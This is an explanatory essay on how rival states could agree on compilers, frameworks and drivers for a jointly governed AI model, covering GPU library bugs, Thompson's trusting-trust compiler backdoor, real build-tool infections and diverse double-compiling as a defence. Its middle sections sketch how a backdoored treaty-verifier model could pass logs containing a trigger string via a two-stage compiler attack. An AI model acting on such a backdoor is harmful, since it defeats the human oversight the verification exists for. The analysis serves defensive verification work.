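# Agreeing on Compilers, Frameworks and Drivers for an AI Model Governed by Rival States

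## What stands between a model's weights and its answers

A trained AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Together with its architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, they define what the model computes. Running the model also requires a software stack, which is all the software between the weights and the answers, from the program that reads the weights file down to the code inside the graphics processor (GPU). The stack changes every few weeks, even when the weights stay fixed for years, and most of the changes come from people who have never heard of the model.

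That is a maintenance problem for most users, but it would be a diplomatic one for a joint model, meaning an AI model that two rival states govern together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a mutually trusted AI system among the ways one state might check claims about another's AI without learning its secrets. No public record shows a joint model in operation, so the evidence on how one could fail comes from ordinary commercial software.

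Suppose two states have approved a set of weights and recorded the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Each state can compute the hash on its own machine, and if the results match, both hold the same file. Some weeks later, the operators install a routine update to a maths library, and a few of the model's answers change. Both states compute the hash again and get the same value as before, because the weights have not changed.

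Something close to this happened in 2026. NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, publishes a package of compilers and libraries called CUDA. One of those libraries, cuBLAS, multiplies matrices, which accounts for most of the computation in running a language model. According to the *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* release notes, the previous update had introduced a bug that made cuBLAS leave out a scaling value when it multiplied matrices stored in NVFP4, a four-bit number format. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, so software scales a whole matrix to fit the format's narrow range and undoes the scaling later. In simplified form, the library should have returned D = s · (A × B), where s is the scaling value, but it returned A × B. A later step that divides by s would then give results that are wrong by a factor of s. The release notes for the faulty version, *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 1*,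 now open with a warning about a critical bug.

The error affected one family of routines, and only on recent GPUs. Two states that installed the same update on different generations of chip could therefore have disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong.

### One prompt on its way down the stack

People write and review source code, which is text. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. Almost every program has dependencies, which are software written by others that it needs in order to be built or run, and these have dependencies of their own.

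When a treaty inspector asks the joint model whether a data centre's log matches its owner's declaration, the text first reaches a framework, the program that holds the model's architecture and calls each operation in turn. PyTorch, the usual example, is open source. PyTorch (2026) counted 2,995 commits (recorded changes to the source) from 487 contributors between versions 2.13 and 2.14. New versions come every seven or eight weeks. PyTorch's *Release 2.11 Schedule Update* (2026) set 23 March for version 2.11, and the schedules for versions 2.12, 2.13 and 2.14 set 13 May, 8 July and 2 September. The commits average more than fifty a day between the last two dates, which gives some idea of how much work it would take to review them.

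The framework may pass the model to a model compiler, which merges and rearranges operations to make them run faster. With or without this step, a maths library such as cuBLAS picks a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. The driver, through which the operating system controls the GPU, loads the kernel and starts it. Firmware, the software that runs inside the device, manages the chip's memory and power. The chip then multiplies, adds and rounds the numbers. The framework turns the results into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling code picks one. The process repeats for each token, several hundred times for a page of text.

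The operating system and the build tools sit beside this path. The operating system can read or alter anything in the machine's main memory except what it has locked itself out of. The build tools, which produced the binaries, include more than one compiler. NVIDIA's compiler works with a general-purpose one that handles the parts of a program that run on the ordinary processor. NVIDIA recently added support for version 16 of GCC and version 22 of Clang, the two main open-source compilers for the C family of languages.

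| Layer | Who writes it | Source open? | New versions | How it can change an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (PyTorch) | Companies and volunteers | Yes | Every 7–8 weeks | Different operation, precision or sampling rule |
| Model compiler (XLA, torch.compile) | Google, the PyTorch project, others | Mostly | Often with the framework | Merges or reorders steps, alters precision |
| Maths libraries (cuBLAS) | Chip vendor | No | With each toolkit, plus patches | Wrong product for some matrix shapes or formats |
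| GPU kernels | Vendor, framework authors, or a compiler | Mixed | With their package, or generated on the spot | Wrong timing between threads, different order of sums |
| Driver | Chip vendor | In part | New branch with each minor CUDA version | Compiles and loads the kernels |
| Firmware | Chip vendor | No | Mostly with the driver | Controls memory and what the chip reports |
| Chip | Vendor and its manufacturer | No | New generation every year or two | Different arithmetic units, physical defects |
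| Operating system (Linux) | Companies and volunteers | Yes | Every 9–10 weeks, fixes in between | Can swap files or change memory |
| Build tools (GCC, Clang) | Companies and volunteers | Yes | One or two major versions a year | Can mistranslate any layer built with them |

It is harder to say how often the vendor's layers change, because NVIDIA ships the same software by several routes. CUDA has gone through five minor versions since the summer of 2025, including 13.4, which reached preview on 17 July 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), with update releases in between. Since 9 March 2026, critical fixes to cuBLAS have also come out as separate patches, according to the notes in NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2*. NVIDIA also releases a monthly package of PyTorch with its own libraries, described in its *PyTorch Release Notes*, and operators who follow that route replace much of the stack every month.

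The two states also cannot choose updates one layer at a time, because approving one component tends to require approving others. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announces that from version 2.15 the project will publish no ready-built binaries for any CUDA 12 release, so a delegation that wants to keep an approved CUDA 12 toolkit must stay on PyTorch 2.14 or compile the framework itself. The choice of toolkit also affects which driver is needed. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* lists a separate driver branch for each minor version from 13.0 to 13.4. Programs built for any CUDA 13 release will run on the oldest of these branches, but the features new in 13.4 need the newest.

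Freezing the whole software stack along with the weights may solve the problem for a while, but it also preserves the stack's bugs. The release that fixed the scaling error also fixed a compiler bug that, according to NVIDIA, had been present since CUDA 12.8. A GPU runs its threads in groups, and where a program branches, some threads in a group may take a different path from the others before they rejoin. In kernels with nested branches, the rejoining could fail and leave stale values behind. Two states that had frozen their stack at 12.8 would have kept that bug until they ended the freeze.

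### Compilers on the machine that gives the answers

Some GPU code is compiled only after the software reaches its users, so the two states could not check everything by inspecting and hashing a finished set of binaries.

NVIDIA's tools can compile a kernel only as far as PTX, an intermediate code that no chip runs directly. The PTX must still be translated for the particular GPU in the machine, and the driver can do this when the model first needs the kernel. Modular, which makes the Mojo programming language and the MAX software for running models, used to rely on the driver for this step. It explains in a forum post, *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*, that the first run of a model behaved unpredictably because kernels were compiling on initial use, and that it switched to finishing compilation in advance with a separate NVIDIA compiler library. The switch tied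 its software more closely to the hardware and drivers that the library's version supports.

Other compilers stay on the machine by design. CUDA 13.4 Update 1 includes NVRTC, which compiles GPU source code while a program is running, and PyTorch's torch.compile generates kernels for a model when the model first runs. In these set-ups, the binary that produces the answers does not exist during the inspection. A compiler will make it later, on a machine in one state or the other, so the compiler is part of the deployed system and needs approval like everything else.

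Even when every kernel has been compiled beforehand, software must still choose among them. cuBLAS holds many kernels for the same multiplication and selects one using rules of thumb based on the shape of the matrices, the number format and the GPU model. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* describes two bugs that show how this choice can affect whether the result is correct. One, dating from CUDA 12.8, could give wrong results while the GPU was busy with other work, so the same prompt, weights and binaries might produce a correct answer at one time and an incorrect one at another. In NVIDIA's testing, it appeared only with settings that the library's selection rules had returned for the NVFP4 number format. The other, from CUDA 12.6 Update 2, affected a method that splits a long sum into pieces, computes them separately and adds the results. The total could be wrong if the number of pieces did not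 divide the length evenly and the pieces came out at certain sizes.

The two delegations' list would therefore have to cover not only the approved files but also the compilers, the settings that steer selection, the model of GPU and probably the load. They could shorten the list by compiling everything once, hashing the results and forbidding any later compilation. Modular's switch suggests that at least part of this is practical, though Modular wanted predictable speed and faced no adversary.

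### What each state has to suspect

In ordinary computer security, the owner of a system trusts its own staff and usually its vendors, and defends against everyone else. The rival states that govern a joint model have no such group that they all trust.

Research on verifying AI treaties already drops some of the usual assumptions about trust. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to get round the checks come from well-resourced states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want methods that hold "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance", and they count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of relying on security features inside AI chips. Both works are mostly about one state checking what another does with its own computers. When the checker is itself a shared machine, the states sharing it have reason to suspect its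 components.

Either state could attack the software stack. Each may suspect the other, or a vendor that is subject to the other's law and might have to obey a secret order. Neither state accepts the other's word or tools as evidence.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone adds deliberately and that a chosen input or condition triggers. A treaty verifier with a backdoor could judge thousands of logs correctly but pass any log that contains a particular string of characters. If the chip vendor is based in state A, state B will worry most about the closed libraries, the driver and the firmware. State A has less to fear from those, but it will closely examine the open framework, where a patient contributor working for B needs only to get one change accepted among several thousand others. A state that dislikes a true finding can also point to last month's update and falsely allege tampering,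 which is easier because it requires no code. Being unable to disprove such an accusation is about as serious a failure as missing a real backdoor.

The last part of the definition, about tools, narrows the options most. A vendor's digital signature on an update shows that the file came from the vendor, which doesn't reassure a state that suspects the vendor. If A writes and runs a scanner, the results convince only A. Both states can rely on a check only if each can repeat it with software and hardware of its own choosing, or if they examined the equipment together before it went into use. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". They describe a setting in which only mutually approved code may run, inside a protected area of the chip, but add that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

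### Sabotage, honest error and harmless drift

When a model's answer changes after a software update, the cause may be sabotage, an honest error, or harmless drift, in which the software works as it should but its arithmetic comes out slightly different in the last digits. These can look the same from outside, but they call for different responses. Sabotage may end the agreement, an error needs a patch, and drift needs no action.

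The best public account of an honest error of this kind is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic runs its Claude models partly on TPUs, Google's AI chips, whose programs pass through a compiler named XLA. The models compute next-token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. Parts of the program that should have agreed on the most probable token were therefore working at different precision. They sometimes disagreed, and that token was dropped from consideration. Engineers noticed this in December 2024 and worked around it. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper compiler bug in a fast approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens, which occasionally returned completely wrong results.

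The fault would concern treaty delegates because it was hard to reproduce and detect. The routine gave wrong results only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests that a machine handles together) and certain model configurations. The errors also depended on which operations ran before and after the routine, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the degradation that users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic confirmed the fault in one model and suspected it in a second. It could not reproduce the fault in a third model but reversed the change there anyway.

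The fault lay dormant for months, appeared only under narrow conditions, changed when engineers looked for it and went undetected in testing. A saboteur would want a fault much like this, but there is no reason to think this one was anything but an accident. Anthropic could treat it as an accident because it trusted its own engineers and was working on the repair with the team behind the compiler. Rival delegations reading the same evidence would not have those reasons to treat it as one.

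Drift is far more common. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, quotes the cuBLAS documentation of the time, which said that a given toolkit version produces bit-for-bit identical results on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units, but that results may differ between versions. NVIDIA also warns that the same function may give different results on GPUs of different architectures. These differences usually go unnoticed. But if two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can determine which one the model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice. Two correct installations may then write visibly different paragraphs. A saboteur could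 therefore pass off small enough changes as drift, and a state that wants to allege tampering could use drift as a pretext.

Fixing the arithmetic can rule out drift, though it slows computation somewhat, and any difference that remains deserves investigation. Telling an error from sabotage is harder because the two differ in intent, which a binary doesn't record. A compiler fault that NVIDIA lists among the known issues in CUDA 13.2 Update 2 illustrates the difficulty. Some matrix kernels copy their next inputs to a separate place so that the new numbers don't overwrite the ones the chip is still multiplying. The compiler can wrongly treat this copy as redundant and delete it, and the kernel may then give wrong results. A reviewer who reads the source code will still find the copy there, even though it is missing from the binary.

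## How a compiler can hide a backdoor that its source code does not show

NVIDIA's compiler deletes the copy from some matrix kernels by accident. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how someone could cause that kind of mismatch between source and binary on purpose and make it survive every later rebuild. He explained the method in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, published the next year as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). In a trusting-trust attack, a compiler binary inserts a backdoor into programs and into new copies of itself, while all the source code stays clean.

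The attack works because many compilers are written in the language they compile. The C compiler is written in C, so building a new version requires a binary of some earlier C compiler.

### Thompson's three steps

Thompson starts with a program that prints its own source code. The program can't simply store a full copy of its text, because the copy would have to contain itself. Instead, it stores most of its text as data and prints that data twice, once as code and once as data. An English sentence can do something similar: Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following this instruction produces the same sentence again. The program can also carry any amount of extra material and copy it along with the rest, which Thompson uses later.

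Thompson's second step shows that a compiler's binary can contain information that its source does not. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and the compiler has to turn those two characters into the number 10. The compiler's own source can do this with a line that amounts to "for `\n`, return `\n`". The number 10 appears nowhere in it. When the existing binary compiles that line, it puts the number into the new binary. Somebody must have written 10 into the source once, compiled it, installed the result and then replaced the 10 with `\n`. Thompson explains the procedure using a rarer character, the vertical tab, whose number is 11, and calls it the nearest thing to a "learning" program he has seen.

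The third step uses the same method to add something harmful to the compiler. Thompson adds code that recognises the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and makes the compiled version accept an extra password he has chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this code, so he adds a second piece that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces, using the self-printing trick to reproduce them. He compiles this version once, installs the binary and deletes the additions from the source.

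With S for the clean source of the compiler, G for an honest binary and E for Thompson's, the results are these:

| Source compiled | Output of G | Output of E |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler, S | G | E |
| `login` | Honest `login` | `login` with an extra password |
| Any other program | Correct binary | Correct binary |

The first row shows why deleting the malicious source and rebuilding does not remove the backdoor. The same clean source can compile to either of two binaries, each of which reproduces itself. The result depends only on which binary the builder started with.

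### The code of 1975

Thompson had built the backdoor about eight years before the lecture, but the code remained unpublished for decades. At a talk in March 2023, he said nobody had ever asked him for it. The programmer Russ Cox saw the recording that September, asked for the code, and received two short files. The files, dated June 1975, contain 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes how he ran them in an emulator of the Unix of the time.

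The backdoor code is a text substitution in the preprocessor, the part of the compiler that reads the source line by line. Cox had expected it to work deeper inside the compiler. When the code reaches the line of `login` that encrypts the typed password, it adds an instruction to accept "codenih" as well. When it reaches certain lines of the compiler in the right order, it adds calls to itself and then its own full text. It does nothing if a programmer asks to see the preprocessor's output, where the additions would be visible.

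The clean compiler came to 12,918 bytes once subverted, up about a fifth from 10,724. Cox then compiled the original source with the subverted compiler and again got 12,918 bytes. The new binary differed from the subverted compiler in six bytes because the compiler had stored the name of the source file, and compiling once more produced a binary identical to the one that compiled it. He installed it, rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih". He also wrote a version of the backdoor for the compiler of Go, a modern programming language, and it too survived a rebuild from clean source.

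Thompson released the original compiler once, inside Bell Labs, where he worked. The Programmer's Workbench group (PWB), which ran its own Unix machines, took a copy without knowing what it contained. *Need trojan horse info* (Plotnick, 1983) passes on 1982 messages about what happened from Ritchie and from John Mashey, a PWB member. Mashey recalled that the group found a function name in the binary's list of names that never appeared in the source. He thought they would have missed it if Thompson had bothered to hide the name. Thompson instead remembered a bug of his that made the compiler grow by a byte each time it compiled itself, according to an email quoted in *Thompson trojan put into practice* (Linderman, 2021). Linderman himself recalled that a colleague listed the binary's names, possibly because of the extra byte.

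The accounts also conflict on how the backdoor ended, though in both the clue that exposed it was in the binary. Ritchie wrote that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied a clean binary from another system. Thompson wrote that the group tinkered with the compiler until the self-copying part broke, and he was not sure they ever understood what they had.

Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained the backdoor. He added that the US National Security Agency was first acquiring Unix around that time, "and there was considerable temptation".

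### The Pentagon had asked for source code

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document he could no longer identify, about the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. It was a 1974 review by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who later sent him a copy. The passage, which 3OHA's *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022) reprints, describes a compiler that recognises when it is compiling the most privileged part of Multics and adds a backdoor. Multics' PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I, so the backdoor could survive recompilation of the compiler.

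That review took place in circumstances closer to those of a treaty than Thompson's prank did. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall that the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon used Multics, and that its contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver source code. The Air Force could then recompile the system and remove any backdoor patched into the binaries. The review recommended this precaution, and in the same pages explained how a subverted compiler would defeat it.

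Karger and Schell also tested whether a manufacturer would notice tampering. They planted a backdoor in the Multics development system at MIT, left out one instruction so that it would be harmless, and confirmed that Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. Although the published review contained a hint about the backdoor, nobody found it until roughly a year later, when an odd error message came up during an unusually intensive audit at General Motors. The backdoor was an ordinary patch to a binary and didn't involve a compiler, so the episode mostly shows how little anyone checked for tampering.

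The US government eventually responded to the compiler problem in its security criteria for computer systems. For the highest class (A1), the criteria came to require developers to generate new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control, meaning that they record and approve every change to the compiler. This protects a government that trusts whoever keeps the records, but a rival state would want to know who compiled the controlled compiler and what they used to compile it.

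### How much the moral proves

Thompson closed his lecture with a moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of checking the source code would help.

His example proves only the second sentence. Competent and honest reviewers can read every line of the compiler and of `login`, rebuild both and still install a backdoor. Reading more carefully would not help, because the backdoor is not in the source code they read.

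The first sentence makes a stronger claim. Taken literally, it would rule out a joint model, because neither state could trust code that the other wrote. Even a state that wrote everything itself would not be protected unless "everything" included the levels down to the chip. Thompson says that he could have attacked an assembler, a loader (the program that brings others into memory) or the processor's microcode, and that the bug gets harder to find at each lower level.

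Some checks can still work. The PWB group found a suspicious name with a standard tool that lists what a binary contains. A more careful attacker would remove the name and might subvert the listing tool as well, but the backdoor would then have to recognise and alter each additional tool correctly, and the other side may bring a tool that the attacker has never seen. The backdoor can also fail to recognise the compiler. Cox points out that Thompson's code could not have copied itself in the previous release of Unix, because the preprocessor skipped any file that did not start with a "#", and the compiler's own source did not. A harmless rewrite of a few lines may therefore be enough to stop a backdoor from copying itself. This offers little protection if the attacker also supplies the updates and can adjust the backdoor each time.

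Deliberate defences against such a backdoor are more reliable than luck. One is to build the compiler's source by way of a second, independent compiler and compare the results. Another is to keep a compiler from ever depending on its own binary. Cox, who worked on Go, explains that each version of its compiler builds with an earlier release, going back to Go 1.4, which is a C program. Anyone can repeat the whole chain without having to trust a Go binary. They do have to trust the C compiler they start from, but a state can at least choose one that its rival did not supply.

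### Two states exchange their source code

Suppose state A provides the compiler for the joint model as both source and binary. State B's reviewers read the source for months and find nothing wrong. They then compile it with the binary they received, and the hash of the output matches the hash of A's binary. This match shows only that the binary reproduces itself. In Thompson's argument, both the honest compiler G and the subverted compiler E reproduce themselves when they compile the clean source S.

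An honest state A also could not clear itself of a false accusation by opening more source code or inviting more reviewers, because a guilty A could do the same.

B therefore needs at least one way to build the compiler from source without using a binary from A, and the terms of the exchange could rule this out even if nobody lies. Mashey remembered that an old C compiler could seldom compile Ritchie's newest compiler source, because the language kept changing. The PWB group therefore always had to take a new binary along with the new source, which he wrote helped the trap considerably. The two states could avoid this by refusing any compiler version that they cannot build with a compiler both already hold. This would slow their adoption of new language features.

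It is less obvious which programs such a rule should cover. Thompson said he could have targeted any program that handles other programs, and much of a machine-learning stack fits that description. The discussion below applies his argument to the stack and does not report known attacks.

Like Thompson's C compiler, GCC and Clang can each compile their own source, and developers use them to build much of the rest of the stack, including other compilers. They would be the most natural place for a backdoor that has to survive rebuilds.

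The compilers nearer to the model, such as XLA, torch.compile, NVRTC and the PTX translator in the driver, compile models or kernels, not their own source. A backdoor in XLA could change the numbers in every program it produces, but a clean rebuild of XLA would remove the backdoor unless the build tools put it back. A complete attack in Thompson's style would therefore need two stages, in which a subverted Clang recognises XLA's source and inserts a backdoor, and the resulting XLA recognises the treaty verifier. The attacker would have to predict the relevant lines of two large programs that change every few weeks.

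Hiding a backdoor in NVIDIA's closed components would not require Thompson's technique, because the delegates cannot read the source code of cuBLAS or the firmware. Thompson had to hide his backdoor from people who could read the source.

### Infected build tools since 2009

Attackers have corrupted build tools several times since Thompson's lecture. The case most like the attack he described is a virus that appears to have had no purpose.

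The Induc virus infected Delphi, a commercial programming environment. According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, when an infected program ran on a machine with Delphi, the virus added its code to a copy of the source of one standard library file, compiled the copy, replaced the original compiled file with the result and deleted the altered source. Every program that Delphi then built on that machine carried the virus. Aleksandr Alekseev, a Russian programmer, identified it in August 2009, after it had circulated for about a year. By then it had reached a popular media player, a messaging client and vendors' lists of approved software, and the security company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected programs, according to iTnews' *Vendors warn over Win32.Induc virus that attacks Delphi*. Some criminals who wrote programs to steal bank details had also shipped it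 unknowingly.

According to Securelist, the virus took so long to find because it did nothing except spread, which gave antivirus software nothing to detect. A dormant backdoor in a treaty verifier would be just as hard to detect.

Lipovský (2011), in *Win32/Induc.C*, thought the virus's author had probably drawn on Thompson's paper. As in Thompson's attack, the developers' source stayed clean and the infection copied itself through compilation. But the virus altered a library, not the compiler, so a correct copy of one file would have repaired an installation, at least until somebody ran another infected program. Securelist doubted that criminals would adopt the method. Two years later Lipovský analysed a version that downloaded a password stealer and restored the library's original source text after compiling the altered text.

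XcodeGhost reached many more people with a simpler trick. Xcode, Apple's official tool for building iPhone apps, was nearly 3 GB and slow to download from Apple's servers for users in China. Someone posted links to copies on a Chinese file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that the copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 contained an extra file of compiled code. Its follow-up, *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps*, describes a changed setting that forced the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program, to include that file in every app. Infected apps passed Apple's review and sent details of the user's device to a remote server. They affected 128 million customers and numbered more than 2,500, according to internal Apple emails that came out in a later lawsuit and were reported in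 Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*.

XcodeGhost resembled Thompson's attack only in that the source code of the infected apps was clean. It did not copy itself into new versions of Xcode. A check of Apple's digital signature revealed the added files, the build logs listed the forced inclusion of the malicious code, and developers could fix an app by recompiling it with the official Xcode. Rival states could also recompile, but they would need an official copy of the compiler that they all accept.

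Nobody has established who made XcodeGhost, but the US government had already studied the method. The Intercept's *Apple's App Store Got Infected With the Same Type of Malware* (2015) connects it with a presentation at a secret CIA conference in 2012, which documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden had revealed. According to Palo Alto Networks, the speakers were from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They showed how a doctored version of Xcode could produce apps that extracted data from users' devices.

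Other attackers have altered the source code that an unmodified compiler receives. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses a program that intruders installed on the build machines of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. The program watched for the compilation of the company's main product and swapped in an altered source file. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it put the original file back after the compilation finished. Like Thompson's reviewers, SolarWinds' programmers could have reviewed their source and found it clean.

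None of these later attacks used a compiler backdoor that survives when the compiler is rebuilt from clean source. Cox says attackers don't need one while so few people compare binaries with their source. Two states governing a joint model would compare them, and would probably also guard their build machines and refuse downloads from forums. These precautions would block XcodeGhost and make a SolarWinds-style attack much harder, which would give a determined state more reason to try Thompson's method.

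## Checking a compiler with a second, independent compiler

Thompson's backdoor survives only while every rebuild of the compiler is done with a subverted binary, so a state with another compiler could remove it by compiling the suspect compiler's source with that one. Comparing the result with the suspect binary would not be enough to reveal tampering, because two untampered compilers produce different instructions from the same source, and the files would differ anyway.

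Henry Spencer posted a few sentences in 1998 describing a way around this. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) developed the idea into a full procedure with a formal proof. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) adds a second compilation, after which the two files should be identical.

### The procedure

Suppose state A supplies a compiler and state B wants to check it. In Wheeler's notation, c stands for a compiler's binary and s for its source. B needs four things:

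- cA, the binary that A supplied
- sA, which A says is the source of cA
- sP, the source of the parent, which is the compiler that A says it used to build cA (often an earlier version of the same compiler, sometimes the same version)
- cT, the trusted compiler, which B chooses

B then takes these steps:

1. Repeat the build that A describes, using A's own parent binary, and confirm that the result is identical to cA.
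2. Compile sP with cT. The result, called stage 1, is a working version of the parent that B's own compiler has produced.
3. Compile sA with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with cA, bit for bit.

Step 1 serves as a control. If B cannot reproduce cA even with A's tools, B doesn't yet know all the build settings, and a mismatch in step 4 would be weak evidence of a backdoor. Step 1 cannot detect Thompson's backdoor, because a subverted compiler reproduces itself.

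To see why stage 2 should match, take a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two good C compilers will turn it into two different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. A compiler is a program too, and its output is another binary. Stage 1 and A's parent compiler, cP, are different files because different compilers built them. But both carry out the instructions in sP, and those instructions settle which machine code to produce for a given input. If both receive sA, they should produce the same file. With c(s, C) for the binary that compiler C makes from source s:

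cA = c(sA, cP)

stage 2 = c(sA, stage 1), where stage 1 = c(sP, cT)

The way cT generates code affects stage 1's machine code, and perhaps its speed, but not stage 2. B can even use a cT that produces code for a different kind of processor, which Wheeler considers an advantage.

The compilers from Thompson's lecture illustrate the check. As before, S is the clean source, G the honest binary and E the subverted one. Thompson's compiler builds itself, so sP and sA are both S. B's compiler turns S into G′, which behaves like G but has different machine code.

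| Step | A supplied G | A supplied E |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration: the supplied binary compiles S | G | E |
| Stage 1: cT compiles S | G′ | G′ |
| Stage 2: G′ compiles S | G | G |
| Stage 2 against the supplied binary | Identical | Different |

If A supplied E, stage 2 is still G, because E took no part in making it. B runs E only for the regeneration, and after that E is only a file to compare. In Cox's reconstruction, the subverted binary was so much larger that B could have noticed the difference from file size alone.

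### What the proof assumes

Wheeler proved that if stage 2 and cA are identical, then cA does exactly what sA specifies. He also proved that the two files will be identical under normal conditions, including that nobody has tampered with the compilers, so a mismatch means that at least one assumption is false. He used an automated prover to find the proofs and a separate program to check them, so an attacker's realistic hope is to make one of the assumptions false.

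| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| cT translates sP correctly | An accidental error will usually cause a mismatch. A backdoor in cT that has the same effect as the one in cA causes a false match. |
| The compiler that sP describes translates sA correctly | The files can still match, but both contain the same mistranslation. |
| That compiler always gives the same output for the same input, on every machine involved | The files differ although nobody has tampered with them. |
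| A built cA from sA and sP in the way it described | The files differ, because of either an incomplete record or a backdoor. |
| B's machine and comparison tool are honest, and B compares the file that will actually run | Neither a match nor a mismatch means anything. |

B's compiler, cT, is called "trusted", but it can be full of bugs and even contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this one job. Independently written programs do sometimes fail on the same input, but here only the inputs sP and sA matter, and a self-copying backdoor has to be written deliberately.

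The last assumption in the table can also fail if a subverted operating system returns a clean compiler when the file is read but runs a different one. Wheeler suggests shutting the suspect machine down and reading its storage from another machine.

Most of these failures cause false alarms, and a mismatch does not show which assumption failed. Two delegations would need to find the cause before anyone made an accusation, and the published trials give some idea of how much work that could take.

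### Trials on real compilers

For the first public demonstration, in 2005, Wheeler checked the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), using GCC as the trusted compiler. He had built the tcc binary himself and had good reason to think it was clean, but stage 2 did not match it. He eventually traced the mismatch to two harmless causes.

One cause was a bug in how tcc handled negative numbers. tcc can store a small constant in one byte instead of four. To decide whether a constant fits, it cuts the number down to eight bits and checks whether the value changes. When tcc compiled this test in its own source, it lost the sign. A tcc compiled by tcc therefore wrote some instructions in six bytes, where a tcc compiled by GCC used three. The other cause was a type of number that took up twelve bytes but used only ten. tcc never set the remaining two, so their contents depended on the surrounding system. After Wheeler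 worked around both problems in the source, the files matched.

The sign bug was already on tcc's list of known defects, but he recognised it only after laboriously tracking it down. The two versions of the instructions were encoded differently but did the same thing when they ran. If B had found this difference in a compiler from A, it would have had an unexplained mismatch in a security check, even though both encodings were correct.

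In 2009 Wheeler tried the method on a compiler that contained a backdoor. The researcher Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, a correct one and a malicious one that altered a login program and copied its additions into new versions of itself. Both compiled a factorial program in the same way, and both reproduced themselves from the clean source. Stage 2 matched the correct compiler and differed from the malicious one. A listing of the differences showed code that compared the input with the source of the login program, which no compiler needs to do. This was the only one of Wheeler's trials with a real backdoor, and it was an easy case because the source of the clean compiler fills about a page.

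To test whether DDC would work on a large compiler, Wheeler applied it to GCC. He and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a Linux-based operating system, but could not because Fedora's developers had not recorded enough about how they built it. Wheeler then built his own binary from the source of GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's C compiler as cT. He had to use an old version because Intel's compiler gave errors on several newer ones.

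The files still differed at first. GCC stores the name of its build directory in the binary, so both builds had to use the same name. One build script also relied on an outdated form of a standard command. The cause that took longest to find was that GCC's build instructions copied an existing support library at one stage instead of recompiling it. The finished binary therefore mixed two compilers' output, although GCC's documentation described a complete rebuild. Once Wheeler forced the library to recompile, the files matched bit for bit.

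This trial shows that DDC can handle an industrial compiler, but Wheeler built the GCC binary for the trial, so the result does not establish that the copies of GCC then in use were clean. He also left out the assembler, the linker, the C library and the operating system, and Thompson had named the assembler and the loader as other places to hide a backdoor. B can include the omitted components by treating them as part of the compiler, but it then has to compile and review much more source code.

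Others have since used the method. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a check of GNU Mes, a small C compiler and Scheme interpreter used as a starting point for building whole operating systems. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got an identical binary each time. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on a binary, apart from his own. But he thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the distributions shared so many components and three of the checks used versions of the same compiler. The page also lists a 2018 work by Yrjan Skrimstad, who put Thompson's attack into a Go compiler and detected it by running DDC with three starting compilers. None of these runs found a backdoor planted by a real attacker.

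### A different trusted compiler for each state

The proof allows A and B to trust different compilers as cT. Suppose both want to build the joint model's software with a particular GCC binary. Each side can run the check on its own premises with a compiler it wrote itself. If its stage 2 matches the proposed binary, that side has its own evidence that the binary corresponds to the source, without having used the other's compiler or relied on the other's report.

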